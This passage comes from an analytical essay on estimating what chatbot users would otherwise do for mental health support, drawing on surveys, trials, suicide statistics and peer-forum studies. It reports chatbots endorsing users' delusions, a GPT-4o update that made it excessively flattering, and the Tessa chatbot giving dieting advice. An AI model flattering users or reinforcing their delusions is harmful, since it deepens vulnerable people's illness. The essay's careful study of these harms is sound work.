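| Source of support after Ash | Used at all | Relied on most |
|---|---|---|
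| General-purpose AI | 40.4% | 27.1% |
| None sought | 30.1% | 26.0% |
| Friends, family or partner | 33.7% | 16.4% |
| Private therapist or counsellor | 16.5% | 8.1% |
| Other mental health or wellbeing apps | 17.7% | 5.5% |
| NHS services | 14.9% | 4.9% |
| Books, podcasts or self-help programmes | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Support groups | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Online forums or social media | 8.5% | 1.8% |
| Workplace support | 3.1% | 0% |
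| Other | 6.9% | 4.4% |

The right-hand column is roughly a counterfactual mix for a regulator deciding whether to remove one app. For a rule that also covered general-purpose chatbots, the assessor would have to reassign the 104 people who relied mainly on them. If they split the same way as the other 280, about 36% would have sought no support, 23% would have relied mainly on friends or family and 18% on a therapist or the NHS. That assumption is doubtful, because people who go straight to ChatGPT may be the least inclined to talk to a person. Most of Verasight's respondents, by contrast, said they had friends or family to talk to. The two surveys differ in country, product and wording, but the gap is about what one would expect if people believe they can turn to friends more often than they actually do.

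The Ash survey has serious limitations. Only 5.3% of the people invited responded, and they had typically used the app for 10 sessions, compared with 2 for those who did not reply. Slingshot ran the survey and has an interest in finding that its users had no better alternative. The answer options did not include crisis lines. Some people who sought no support may have needed none, although 57% of those in this group who answered the wellbeing question felt worse than usual. The survey also had no comparison group of people who still had the app, so it can describe where users went but cannot show whether losing Ash made them worse off.

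Character.AI provides a larger but messier natural experiment. In October 2025, after lawsuits and regulatory pressure, the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chat by late November. Researchers could in principle compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after the change. But according to *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), the company enforced age limits weakly and young people could sign up with a false age. The comparison would therefore measure the effect of the rule, including evasion, which is what a parliament needs to know. It would be much less useful for estimating what happens to teenagers who really stop.

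Evidence on the restriction so far covers how users reacted more than what they did instead. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), some users said the age limits took away something they relied on to cope, and asked for time to adjust and for alternatives. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) collected 30 cases in which a company changed or removed an AI companion, and compared Reddit discussion before and after each one. Such posts can reveal distress soon after it happens, but they reveal little about teenagers who weren't bothered and found other things to do, because those teenagers had less reason to post.

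OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, has a similar limitation. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the company made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, restored the older model for paying users after protests, and then announced that it would end developers' access in February 2026. Some users mourned the older model, and one quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote of having "lost my digital friend". *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) identified at least 406 posts involving emotional engagement among the topics that surged in the week after GPT-5 appeared. But these users still had GPT-5, so their reactions are evidence about a change of design and reveal little about life without chatbots.

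Chatbot outages may help show what users would otherwise do, because their timing usually has nothing to do with how users feel. If messages to crisis lines or posts on support forums rise while a popular chatbot is offline for a few hours at night and fall back afterwards, some users were probably choosing between the chatbot and those services. Most people will wait for the chatbot to return, so an outage would reveal urgent substitutions but miss slow ones, such as using the chatbot and putting off therapy for a year.

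### Having a therapist and confiding in a chatbot

All these methods tend to classify people by the support they have. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes the case of Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025, aged 29. She had a therapist, attentive parents and a best friend. Months after her death, the friend looked through her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with a ChatGPT "therapist" called Harry, in which she had disclosed suicidal thoughts. A survey would have recorded her as someone who used a chatbot alongside professional care, even though she had told only the chatbot about those thoughts.

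Laura Reiley believes that the chatbot kept her daughter from opening up to other people. If so, the baseline is a conversation with someone who could have acted. But her daughter might also have told no one. Insel notes that most people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent when a clinician asks, and this was true long before chatbots existed. The record of the daughter's conversations can't show which would have happened.

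For groups, researchers could learn more by asking about disclosures than about services. They could ask people what the most serious thing they have told a chatbot is, and who else knows it. Existing surveys come close to this. Most American 12-to-21-year-olds who used chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it, according to McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 35 of 42 psychology students who were or had been in treatment had not told their therapist about their chatbot conversations. But half of those 42 were former patients, some of whom may have finished therapy before they tried a chatbot. In both surveys, people who kept quiet about the chatbot may still have told someone about the problem they discussed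 with it.

### When chatbots change the alternatives

In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association closed its helpline and offered a chatbot called Tessa, which it soon took down after complaints that the chatbot had given dieting advice. If a researcher had surveyed Tessa's users the week after the helpline closed, few could have said that they would otherwise call it. Tessa would have looked better because its main alternative was gone. A baseline without the helpline would suit someone with an eating disorder deciding whether to use Tessa that week, but the association's decision to close the helpline should be judged against keeping it open.

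Less visible versions of this may be happening wherever chatbots spread. Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone gives their attention to a companion chatbot, their friends and relatives lose company and support too. A forum may stay open to newcomers but have fewer people able to help them once its experienced members drift away. In either case, a survey of users today would find weaker alternatives than the ones chatbots originally displaced, and would understate the harm. A survey can also overstate the harm if chatbots have taken over routine conversations and left volunteers with more time for people in serious trouble.

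Measuring early solves part of this problem. Before introducing a chatbot, a health service can record how many people use its helpline, how long they wait and how many give up. It can then keep the helpline open in some regions while it introduces the chatbot in others. After the helpline has closed everywhere, asking users will no longer reveal what they would have done without the chatbot.

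## Estimating outcomes with no support

About a quarter of the former Ash users who answered Slingshot's survey mostly went without support once the app was gone. To compare a chatbot with that alternative, an assessor needs to know how similar people fare without support. Many recover, some get worse and a very small number die by suicide. Trials and follow-up studies provide figures for recovery and deterioration, but they are too small to measure an outcome as rare as suicide, so the assessor has to start from suicide rates in whole populations.

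### Recovery and deterioration without treatment

Depression often goes away without treatment. In *Estimating remission from untreated major depression* (2013), Whiteford and colleagues combined 19 studies of untreated people. They counted someone as recovered if they no longer qualified for the diagnosis or scored below the cut-off on a symptom scale. They estimated that 23% of adults recruited through primary care recover within three months, 32% within six months and 53% within a year. *One-year recovery rates for young people with depression and/or anxiety* pooled five studies of people aged 10 to 24 and estimated a similar recovery rate of 54% after a year without specific treatment.

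These averages probably overstate the prospects of seriously ill people. Whiteford and colleagues warn that their samples may contain too many mild and moderate cases, and that the results may not hold for severe depression.

Short-term estimates also vary. *What is the short-term remission rate for people with untreated depression?* (Mekonen, Ford and colleagues, 2022) pooled 16 trials with waiting-list control groups and found that only 12.5% of people in those groups recovered within 4 to 12 weeks. Part of the gap is due to the short follow-up, since the median trial lasted 8 weeks. But Whiteford and colleagues also found less recovery among people on waiting lists than among primary-care patients.

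A chatbot can look helpful or harmful depending on which of these figures is used as the baseline. Suppose 18% of its depressed users recover within three months. It appears to bring about 5 or 6 extra recoveries per 100 people when compared with the 12.5% on waiting lists, but to prevent 5 when compared with the 23% in primary care.

The untreated people in these studies could also still get support by talking to friends, posting on a forum or reading a self-help book. If such support works, people with no support will recover less often than the people in these studies did. An assessor who uses the 53% figure for "no support" and then assigns higher figures to people who have friends or forums will count some of the benefit of that support twice.

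The best available figures on deterioration come from the control groups of trials. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* analysed 13 trials of online therapy courses that people complete without a therapist, using data on 3,805 adults with symptoms of depression. In the control groups, 9.1% deteriorated, compared with 5.8% of those who took a course. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* found that 13% of young people in control groups deteriorated, compared with 6% in therapy. Control groups in therapy trials range from waiting lists to usual care, so these rates only approximate what happens with no support.

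These rates also depend heavily on how deterioration is defined. The 13% includes only young people who worsened by more than measurement error would readily explain. A reply to that review, *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, estimated that 36% of the control groups and 19% of those in therapy worsened by any amount, after removing measurement error. Therapy therefore prevents deterioration in 7 of every 100 young people under the first definition and 17 under the second. Either definition is defensible, but an assessor has to apply the same one to the chatbot and the baseline.

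### Regression to the mean

People who fill in a questionnaire at a low point tend to score better the next time, even if nothing has helped them, because moods and questionnaire answers both fluctuate. Suppose a student usually scores about 8 on the PHQ-9, where a higher score means worse depression. In a bad week she scores 15 and installs a chatbot. A month later she will probably score near 8 again, and she may credit the chatbot.

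Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the average and spread of scores in a population stay the same, the expected size of the effect is:

**expected later score = average + r × (first score − average)**

Here r is the correlation between people's first and later scores. If the average is 8 and r is 0.6, people who first score 18 will score 8 + 0.6 × 10 = 14 on average the second time. They have improved by 4 points although the population average has not changed. The apparent improvement is larger when the correlation is weaker.

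Studies that only compare users before and after are especially likely to mislead, because people often turn to a chatbot when they feel worst and then drift back towards their usual scores. A control group that was equally distressed at the start solves this problem, since its members will drift back too. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, found that people on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations on average. If a company reports that its depressed users improved by that much, it has shown only that they did as well as people waiting for treatment. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* cites an analysis of trials with treated, placebo and untreated groups, which estimated that spontaneous change accounts for 35% of the improvement in people treated for depression.

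However, not everyone at a low point is about to improve. Someone who starts confiding in a chatbot during the first sleepless days of a manic episode may well get worse for a while, whatever the chatbot replies. Outcomes among depressed adults in a therapy trial are a poor guide to how that person would have fared without the chatbot.

### Why a waiting list differs from no support

People in a wait-list control group expect treatment later, while those in a no-treatment group know that the study will not provide any. This difference may affect how they fare.

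*Waiting list may be a nocebo condition in psychotherapy trials* (Furukawa et al., 2014) compared waiting lists with no treatment. A nocebo is an inactive condition that makes people feel worse, the opposite of a placebo. The paper used network meta-analysis, which can compare two conditions even when few trials include both. For example, if some trials compare cognitive behavioural therapy with a waiting list and others compare it with no treatment, their results can be combined to estimate the difference between a waiting list and no treatment. Across 49 trials with 2,730 participants, the odds of marked improvement were 2.9 times as high with no treatment as on a waiting list (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.7).

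The true odds ratio is probably well below 2.9. In the trials that Cuijpers and colleagues reviewed, symptoms fell by at least half for 16% of people on waiting lists. Multiplying the odds by 2.9 would raise that to about 36% with no treatment, yet only 19% of people receiving usual care improved that much. People are unlikely to do nearly twice as well with no treatment as with usual care. Furukawa and colleagues were themselves cautious about the estimate. They could not repeat the analysis with high-quality trials alone, and the difference was no longer significant when they tried to adjust for publication bias, the tendency of trials with striking results to be published more often.

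The later review by Cuijpers and colleagues is much larger, with 333 trials and 41,480 participants. Therapy outperformed waiting lists by 0.95 standard deviations but usual care by only 0.63. People in therapy improved about equally in both sets of trials, so the gap came mainly from the control groups. People on waiting lists improved by 0.37 standard deviations and those in usual care by 0.64. Cuijpers and colleagues suggest that people on a waiting list put off trying to change until their treatment begins. But usual care often includes some treatment, so its recipients might improve more even if waiting did no harm. The difference in improvement between the control groups was also no longer statistically significant after adjusting for publication bias.

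People might do badly on a waiting list for other reasons too. *Internet psychotherapeutic interventions for anxiety disorders* suggests that some overstate their symptoms at the end of the wait to justify the treatment they were promised, and that others lose heart because they have agreed not to start any other treatment. Such agreements make a waiting list quite unlike ordinary life, in which a person without support may still ring a friend.

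Taking part in a study can also help people. *Effects of a waiting list control design on alcohol consumption* describes a planned trial of how being told to wait affects people who seek help online. It cites indirect evidence that control groups often change more than they would have outside a study, but suggests that being told to wait may have less effect online, where most chatbot trials would presumably recruit. People who struggle alone outside a trial get neither the promise of treatment nor regular attention from researchers.

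If being on a waiting list does make people improve less than they otherwise would, trials with wait-list controls exaggerate a chatbot's benefit over no support and could even hide a net harm. But a wait-list control can be realistic for patients who are actually waiting for therapy. *Methods for pragmatic randomized clinical trials of pain therapies* makes that case for British pain patients, who often face long waits.

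### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) puts the number of weekly users at more than 800 million, which makes at least 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second. These numbers do not show whether ChatGPT made these users' condition better or worse.

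OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve, because small errors matter when a detector looks for something rare. Suppose 1,000 in every million users express suicidal intent in a given week. A detector that catches 800 of them and wrongly flags 700 of the other 999,000 will report 1,500 people, or 0.15%. The true share would be 0.10%, and nearly half of the people flagged would be false alarms. A detector that missed more people could underestimate the share instead.

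It is tempting to compare the 0.15% with a survey that asks people whether they have seriously considered suicide in the past year, and to conclude that ChatGPT users are unusually untroubled. But a yearly figure includes everyone who was affected at any time in twelve months, while a weekly figure includes only those affected that week. For a fixed group of people who use ChatGPT every week, the conversion is:

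**yearly share = 52 × weekly share ÷ average number of weeks in which each affected person shows signs**

If each affected person showed signs in only one week, the yearly share would be 52 × 0.15% = 7.8%. If they showed signs in four weeks on average, it would be about 2%, and if the same people showed signs every week, it would stay at 0.15%. OpenAI did not report in its post how often the same people showed signs again, so nobody outside the company can tell which figure is right.

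Even after conversion, the two figures would measure different things. Everyone who takes a survey is asked its question, whereas a detector can only pick up what users type. Some people with suicidal thoughts never mention them to ChatGPT, and someone worried about a brother may write a message that looks like a sign of their own distress.

### How many deaths to expect by chance

With hundreds of millions of users, some will die by suicide soon after using ChatGPT even if it affects nobody. To estimate how many, an assessor multiplies the number of users by the background rate. The World Health Organization (WHO) put the global suicide rate at 8.9 per 100,000 people in 2021, according to IASP's *New WHO Suicide Data Reaffirms Urgent Need for Global Prevention Efforts* (2025), from the International Association for Suicide Prevention. For 800 million users, that gives:

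**800,000,000 × 8.9 ÷ 100,000 ÷ 52 ≈ 1,370 deaths a week**

Rounding the rate to 9 gives about 1,400. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a later OpenAI figure of 900 million weekly users, which raises the expected number to about 1,540. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* reports indications that more than 20 other people attempt suicide for each adult who dies by suicide. With 1,400 deaths a week, that would mean roughly 28,000 users attempting suicide each week.

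So someone's use of ChatGPT shortly before dying is not, by itself, evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the death. But the calculation can't rule out that ChatGPT caused some of the deaths, because it assumes that ChatGPT has no effect. If ChatGPT raised its users' risk by 5%, about 70 more of them would die each week, or more than 3,500 a year, and a 5% reduction would prevent as many deaths.

An effect of that size would be hard to detect in global statistics. Weekly users make up about a tenth of the world's population, so a 5% rise in their risk would raise the global rate by around 0.5%. The rate fell by about twice that between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

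Most of the expected 1,400 will have used ChatGPT for recipes, homework or work emails. The cases in the news usually involve conversations about suicide, so the calculation for those cases has to start from the 1.2 million people whom OpenAI's detector flags. At the average rate, about 2 of them would die by suicide in the following week. People who are planning suicide face a much higher risk than average, and if theirs were 50 times as high, the number would be about 100. I made up the multiplier because OpenAI's post doesn't report what happened to these users, but the calculation does show that even a death soon after a suicidal conversation might have happened anyway.

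### Correcting for country, age and selection

The global suicide rate is only a starting point, because ChatGPT's users are not a random sample of the world's population. The first correction is for country. WHO's regional rates range from 4.0 per 100,000 in the Eastern Mediterranean to 11.5 in Africa, according to Global Issues' *‘Shift the narrative’ on suicide to prevent loss of 720,000 lives annually* (2025). Applying those two rates to ChatGPT's users would give about 600 and about 1,800 expected deaths a week. A better estimate would multiply the number of users in each country by that country's rate and add up the results.

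The baseline should also match users' age and sex. The global suicide rate includes small children, who almost never die by suicide and seldom have a ChatGPT account, so leaving them out raises the expected number. Global Issues reports that suicide was the third leading cause of death at ages 15 to 29, but a high ranking doesn't imply a high rate, because people of that age rarely die of any cause. For a companion chatbot popular with 15-year-olds, an assessor should use the suicide rate of 15-year-olds in the countries where it operates.

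Selection is the hardest factor to correct for. If distressed people use chatbots more, as the study of 3,843 adolescents suggested, users would have had a higher death rate than others of their age and country even without chatbots. If users' prior risk were 20% above average, the expected number of deaths would rise from 1,370 to about 1,640 a week. Selection can also lower the expected number if people who are very poor or gravely ill seldom use chatbots.

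The assessor should measure this prior risk before people start using the chatbot. If a chatbot makes some users depressed and a researcher then adjusts for how depressed its users are, the researcher would be counting that harm as part of the baseline, and the chatbot would look safer than it is.

After the three corrections, the assessor would still have only the expected number of deaths. To find out whether more users die than expected, researchers would have to count the actual deaths, for instance by linking accounts to death registers under strict privacy rules. Newspaper reports cannot provide that count, because in most deaths no journalist learns whether the person used a chatbot.

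### Case reports and hospital records

Press coverage concentrates on the worst outcomes. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases in which someone's mental health deteriorated around the time they used a chatbot. Of the 61 articles for which they recorded an outcome, 35 concerned a suicide. Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 involved a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. That contrast reflects what editors consider news, and much of the coverage followed lawsuits.

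The evidence in these articles was mostly one-sided. Of the 61, 34 relied mainly on chat logs or screenshots, 8 on the testimony of relatives and only 1 on a police or medical report. Only 4 of the 71 articles mentioned an alternative explanation, and more than half gave no information about the person's psychiatric history. Chat logs can prove that a chatbot wrote something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence of how the person would have fared without the chatbot. To judge that, a reader would want to know about earlier episodes, drug use, lost sleep and trouble at home.

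Morrin and colleagues analysed a larger set of cases, most of which had not come from news coverage. People who believed that a chatbot had harmed them or someone close to them had submitted these 185 reports to the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. Everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm, so the figures don't measure how common such harm is among users.

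Among the 86 reports that gave a date, the onset of harm clustered between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and it also let ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. If the flattery drove the cluster, these users might have been fine with a better-designed chatbot. But chatbot use was also growing, which could have contributed to the cluster. The timing of the reports may have contributed too, because the support group began collecting them in August 2025, and people were perhaps most likely to write in about recent events.

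Doctors who know a patient's history can weigh a chatbot against other possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, clinicians concluded that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors but not the primary cause. Even a careful account of one patient, however, cannot show how that patient would have fared without the chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that such cases can suggest how a chatbot might reinforce delusions but cannot establish that it causes or worsens psychosis.

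With hospital records, researchers rely less on people coming forward. Researchers in Denmark searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for terms such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that they found 38 patients whose illness a chatbot seemed to have made worse, most often by reinforcing delusions. They also found patients who used chatbots in ways that may have helped, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

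Those 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, the same percentage as OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. The match is a coincidence, because the two figures measure different things. OpenAI estimated the share of all users who show possible signs of either condition in a single week, whereas the Danish researchers counted patients whose notes linked a chatbot to some worsening of their illness.

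The 0.07% figure is not the risk of harm to psychiatric patients. As PsyPost's *AI and mental health* explains, doctors in this hospital system do not routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers could find only the cases that patients happened to mention. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, thinks they saw "the tip of the iceberg". He may be right about the number of harmed patients, but the notes also leave out patients whom chatbots helped or did not affect. The risk also depends on how many patients use chatbots, and *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study at a German university clinic, notes that estimates of this are largely absent. Some of the 38 patients might also have got worse without a chatbot, since relapse is common in severe mental illness.

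Østergaard argues that doctors already know enough to advise people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious about using chatbots. That is reasonable advice when a chatbot might endorse a delusion and the patient has safer company. To estimate net harm, though, a hospital would have to ask every new patient about chatbot use, record how ill each one was at the start, and compare relapses among users with relapses among similar patients who do not use chatbots.

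## Benefits of online peer support in trials and forum studies

Peer forums probably make up a small part of most counterfactual mixes, since few former Ash users relied mainly on them. But forums resemble chatbots more than any other human source of support does, because they are usually free, anonymous and open all night. Comparing the two helps show what users gain or lose when a machine writes the replies instead of a person with the same problem.

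### How forums might help

For *Impacts of using peer online forums in mental health*, Lobban and colleagues worked with seven British forums set up by health services, charities and companies. They surveyed 791 users, interviewed 52 and analysed 240 posts, and arrived at four explanations of how forums help.

One benefit is that people who have hidden a problem discover that others have it too, see them accepted, and begin to feel more acceptable themselves. This can reduce self-stigma, the shame people feel about their own illness, even if they only read posts. In the survey, 58% of users said the forum made them feel less alone, while 18% said it did not. For feeling less isolated, the figures were 47% and 21%.

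Forums also provide practical information, which many users trust more when it comes from someone who has been through the same thing. Users who rated their forum as more helpful were more confident in managing their mental health (a correlation of 0.41), as were those who had posted at least once. But confident people may be more willing to post and better at finding what they need.

Helping others may benefit the helper too. Interviewees said giving advice reminded them to follow it themselves and gave them a sense of purpose, and one said, "it makes me feel less useless". Putting a painful experience into words can also bring relief and some distance from it, even if nobody replies.

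The posts that Lobban and colleagues analysed add little support for these explanations, because the researchers selected posts containing the phrase "thank you for" and so were bound to find gratitude. Griffiths, Reynolds and Vassallo (2015), in *An Online, Moderated Peer-to-Peer Support Bulletin Board for Depression*, avoided this problem by reading every post from three separate months on BlueBoard, an Australian forum. Of the 586 posts that discussed advantages or disadvantages of online support, 77% reported advantages. However, people who disliked the forum had less reason to stay and write about it.

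### Griffiths and colleagues' trial of a purpose-built board

Griffiths, Mackinnon and colleagues (2012), in *The Effectiveness of an Online Support Group for Members of the Community*, describe what they believed was the first randomised trial of an online peer support group for depression. They posted a screening questionnaire to 70,000 Australian adults and recruited 311 who were distressed but not seeing a mental health professional. They randomly assigned each person to one of four options for 12 weeks: a moderated discussion board, an automated course in psychological techniques, both, or a control website with questions and information on topics such as nutrition and humour. The table gives the share of respondents in each group who scored above the cut-off for depression.

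| Group | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 87% | 67% | 55% | 46% |
| Course | 81% | 53% | 57% | 58% |
| Board and course | 79% | 48% | 49% | 42% |
| Control website | 79% | 73% | 71% | 65% |

The board group had improved significantly more than the control group at 6 and 12 months, but not at 3 months. The course had a clear early benefit that was no longer significant at 6 months.

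The board's late benefit is hard to explain, because people used the board so little. The researchers asked for four posts a week, and only one person managed that in all 12 weeks. The median was 13 posts in total. Only about a quarter of the board group posted at all in the following three months, yet the group's advantage over the control group kept growing. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that participants may have practised their new communication skills on people around them, or that the board may have prompted them to seek professional help. If it did, an assessor could still credit the board with the benefit, but only where professional help is available.

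Dropout is a more serious difficulty. At 12 months, only 39 of the 80 people assigned to the board gave usable answers about depression, compared with 51 of the 77 assigned to the control website. If everyone who went missing was depressed, about 74% of the board group and 77% of the control group would have been depressed, and the gap between them would shrink from 19 percentage points to 3. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing participants. The trial also fell short of the 500 participants the researchers had wanted. They estimated that one extra person would be free of depression at 12 months for every five or six depressed people given the board, but the confidence interval included harm.

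The board also differed from most forums that people find for themselves. It was closed to outsiders, the researchers introduced new topics every week, and participants received reminders by email and telephone. Griffiths and colleagues warn that an established public forum may work differently.

### Dean and colleagues' trial of a public forum

In *Direction to an Internet Support Group Compared With Online Expressive Writing*, Dean, Potts and Barker (2016) tested pointing people to an existing forum, as a doctor might. They recruited adults in Britain, the United States and Canada who considered themselves depressed or anxious, and 863 completed the first questionnaire. The researchers had directed about two-thirds of the volunteers to the forums on Psych Central, a busy mental health website. They asked the rest to write about an upsetting experience for at least five minutes every two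 weeks and submit the text privately.

Depression, anxiety, social support and satisfaction with life all improved over six months, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any measure. Average depression scores fell from 28.3 to 21.8 in the forum group and from 30.2 to 21.5 in the writing group. This result counts against recognition as an explanation, because people who feel understood by their peers should report a larger gain in social support than people who write alone.

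Most people assigned to the forum hardly used it. Of the 568 who completed the first questionnaire, only 57 are known to have visited it more than twice in six months. Among people who completed that questionnaire, 82% of the forum group had dropped out by the end, compared with about two-thirds of the writing group. The forum group's dropout rate rises to 87% (692 of 795) if it includes people who were assigned to the forum but never completed the first questionnaire.

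Participants' comments help explain why they left. Some found the forum friendly, but more comments were critical. People described being overwhelmed by the number of posts, becoming more anxious as they read, or feeling that their troubles were trivial compared with those of regular members. One wrote that "it felt like nobody else had ever dealt with the same thing". The writing exercise was much more popular than the forum.

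Dean and colleagues also looked for signs that helping others benefited the helpers. They analysed the posts of 48 forum users and found that those who wrote more about other people, as measured by their pronouns, did not improve more. Counting pronouns is a crude way to detect help, and 48 people are too few to settle the question.

Both groups wrote down painful experiences, which may be why both improved. If so, some of a forum's benefit does not depend on other people, and a diary or a chatbot might provide it too. But Dean and colleagues thought it more likely that the scores would have fallen anyway. In six other studies that used the same depression scale, most of the control groups started at around 30 points and fell to around 22, much like both groups in the trial.

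Results within the forum group also support this. People who had used the forum more than twice improved by 6.7 points on average, while those who had used it less or not at all improved by 6.1. The more frequent users were more anxious at the start, so the two groups are not fully comparable, but the forum can hardly have caused the improvement in people who seldom or never opened it.

The trial measured the effect of being sent to a forum, and 85% of the participants had never used an online support group. People who look for a forum themselves may get more out of one. In a counterfactual mix, the people counted under "forum" are those who would have gone there unprompted, so an assessor can't assume that Dean's result applies to them. The result is a better guide for a doctor deciding whether to recommend a forum as an alternative to a chatbot. Dean and colleagues concluded that there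 was not enough evidence to do so.

### Kaplan and colleagues' trial of unmoderated groups

Dropout is a much smaller problem in the trial reported in *Internet peer support for individuals with psychiatric disabilities* (Kaplan, Salzer and colleagues, 2011). The researchers still had data from 83% of participants after a year, according to a conference abstract on the same trial (Kaplan, Solomon and colleagues, 2011). They had randomly assigned 300 Americans with schizophrenia-spectrum or mood disorders to an email discussion list, a bulletin board or a control group. Nobody moderated the list or the board or set topics for discussion. After a year, the groups did not differ in recovery, quality of life, empowerment, social support or distress.

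Participants who were more active in the online groups reported more distress than those who took part less or not at all. Those who described their experience of the groups more favourably also reported more distress. But participants chose how much to post, and people going through a difficult time may post more and be more grateful for a reply. The researchers also added these analyses after the main ones.

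Other studies have found the opposite association. According to *The Association Between Increased Levels of Patient Engagement With an Internet Support*, patients who engaged more with a forum had better mental health six months later. They also had access to an online therapy course and a care manager who encouraged them by phone and email. Griffiths and colleagues cite an earlier study in which frequent users of public depression forums improved more over a year than infrequent users, after adjustment for how depressed they were at the start. In these studies too, people chose how much to use the forum.

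Temple University's *Temple researcher studies effectiveness of online peer support for mental illness* (2011) reports that Mark Salzer, one of Kaplan's co-authors, said participants had found the groups supportive even though the trial detected no marked effect on their wellbeing. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a forum or chatbot improves wellbeing, and an assessor should treat a company's report that most users find its chatbot supportive accordingly.

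The trial does not prove that unmoderated groups have no effect. With 300 people divided among three arms, it could easily have missed an average benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, which would still matter across a large population.

### What established forum users report

Trials involve people whom researchers sent to a forum, whereas Lobban and colleagues surveyed people who were already using one, a group closer to the one an assessor needs to understand. Of the 791 respondents, 75% had symptoms of anxiety or depression above the threshold that England's NHS Talking Therapies service uses to identify clinical cases. Among people who completed treatment with that service in north-west England, the figure was 94%. Forum users are somewhat less unwell than therapy patients, but most have more than everyday worries.

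The researchers repeated the survey after 6 and 12 weeks. Average anxiety started at 10.8 out of 21 and fell by 0.38 points from one survey to the next, or about three-quarters of a point over 12 weeks. Depression did not change significantly.

The study had no control group, so even the small fall in anxiety may have happened without the forums. Only 326 people answered the last survey, and those who had stopped benefiting may have been the most likely to stop replying. The survey could also have missed some benefit. More than half of the respondents had already been using their forum for over a month, so any improvement in their first weeks came too early to be measured.

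Although the interviews were mostly positive, they also revealed several ways in which forums hurt people:

- Someone who posts in despair and hears nothing for a day may take the silence as proof that they are worthless.
- Reading about experiences like their own brought back painful memories for some users.
- A user whose posts about sexuality and identity were taken down became less willing to discuss these subjects in person.
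- Some users felt responsible for strangers. One dropped other things to reply to people in distress, and another feared becoming attached to someone who might relapse and stop posting.
- Forums that were hard to search or navigate could overwhelm people who were already struggling.

Anonymity has costs as well. It made users feel safe enough to post, but one person said it also prevented them from forming attachments.

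Some of these harms would be rarer with a chatbot, which replies within seconds and does not need looking after. Because it needs no looking after, it also cannot offer the satisfaction of having helped somebody. If Lobban and colleagues are right about how forums work, a person who switches from a forum to a chatbot loses that satisfaction and the company of people with the same problem, but can still get information and write things down. The switch may suit someone who only asked questions, but it could be a real loss for a long-standing member who spent most evenings answering them.

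### Pooled estimates

Reviews that combine many studies tend to report larger benefits than these trials do. Yeo, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of digital peer support interventions on physical and mental health*, pooled 118 results from 73 studies and estimated that digital peer support improves mental health by 0.53 standard deviations. They found that informal peer support (0.74) did about as well as online support from professionals (0.60). If those figures applied to ordinary forums, replacing a forum with a chatbot could do considerable harm.

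There are good reasons not to apply the review's pooled estimates to forum users. The review covers forums, apps, social networks, video calls, emails and telephone calls. The estimate for forums and discussion boards alone is 0.21. Some of the studies only compared participants before and after, with an average effect of 0.67, so the pooled estimates include improvement that would have happened without any support. The benefit to mental health was also smaller at later follow-ups. Yeo and colleagues set out to study healthy people, whereas most of the forum users in Lobban's survey had clinically significant symptoms.

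The review's numbers are also hard to reconcile. An overall average should lie between the averages of its parts, but none of the six types of platform has an estimate above 0.42. Western countries supplied 86% of the mental health studies, and the estimate for those countries is only 0.27. Yeo and colleagues also report an advantage of 0.975 standard deviations over the control group in the Kaplan trial, although Kaplan's team found no difference. About 99% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so even a correct average would be a poor guide to any particular forum.

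Part of that variation comes from mixing peer support with other things. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the programmes combined it with components such as online education about mental health. One work they cite as an example of digital peer support is a trial of cognitive therapy, a self-help booklet and repeated assessments. Trials of a single product can have the same problem. *A Web-Based Mental Health Platform for Individuals Seeking Specialized Mental Health Care* describes a trial in which 812 people in Ontario received access to a service called Big White Wall, either immediately or after a delay. The service is moderated and has several components, so comparing the two groups cannot show what its peer support contributed.

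In *Digital Peer Support Mental Health Interventions for People With a Lived Experience*, Fortuna, Naslund and colleagues (2020) reviewed research on serious mental illness and separated peer networks offered alone from those combined with an established programme, such as education about schizophrenia or help with losing weight. The 13 studies they found of combined programmes reported a variety of improvements. The only study they found of a peer network by itself, a randomised trial of an email list and a bulletin board, showed no benefit.

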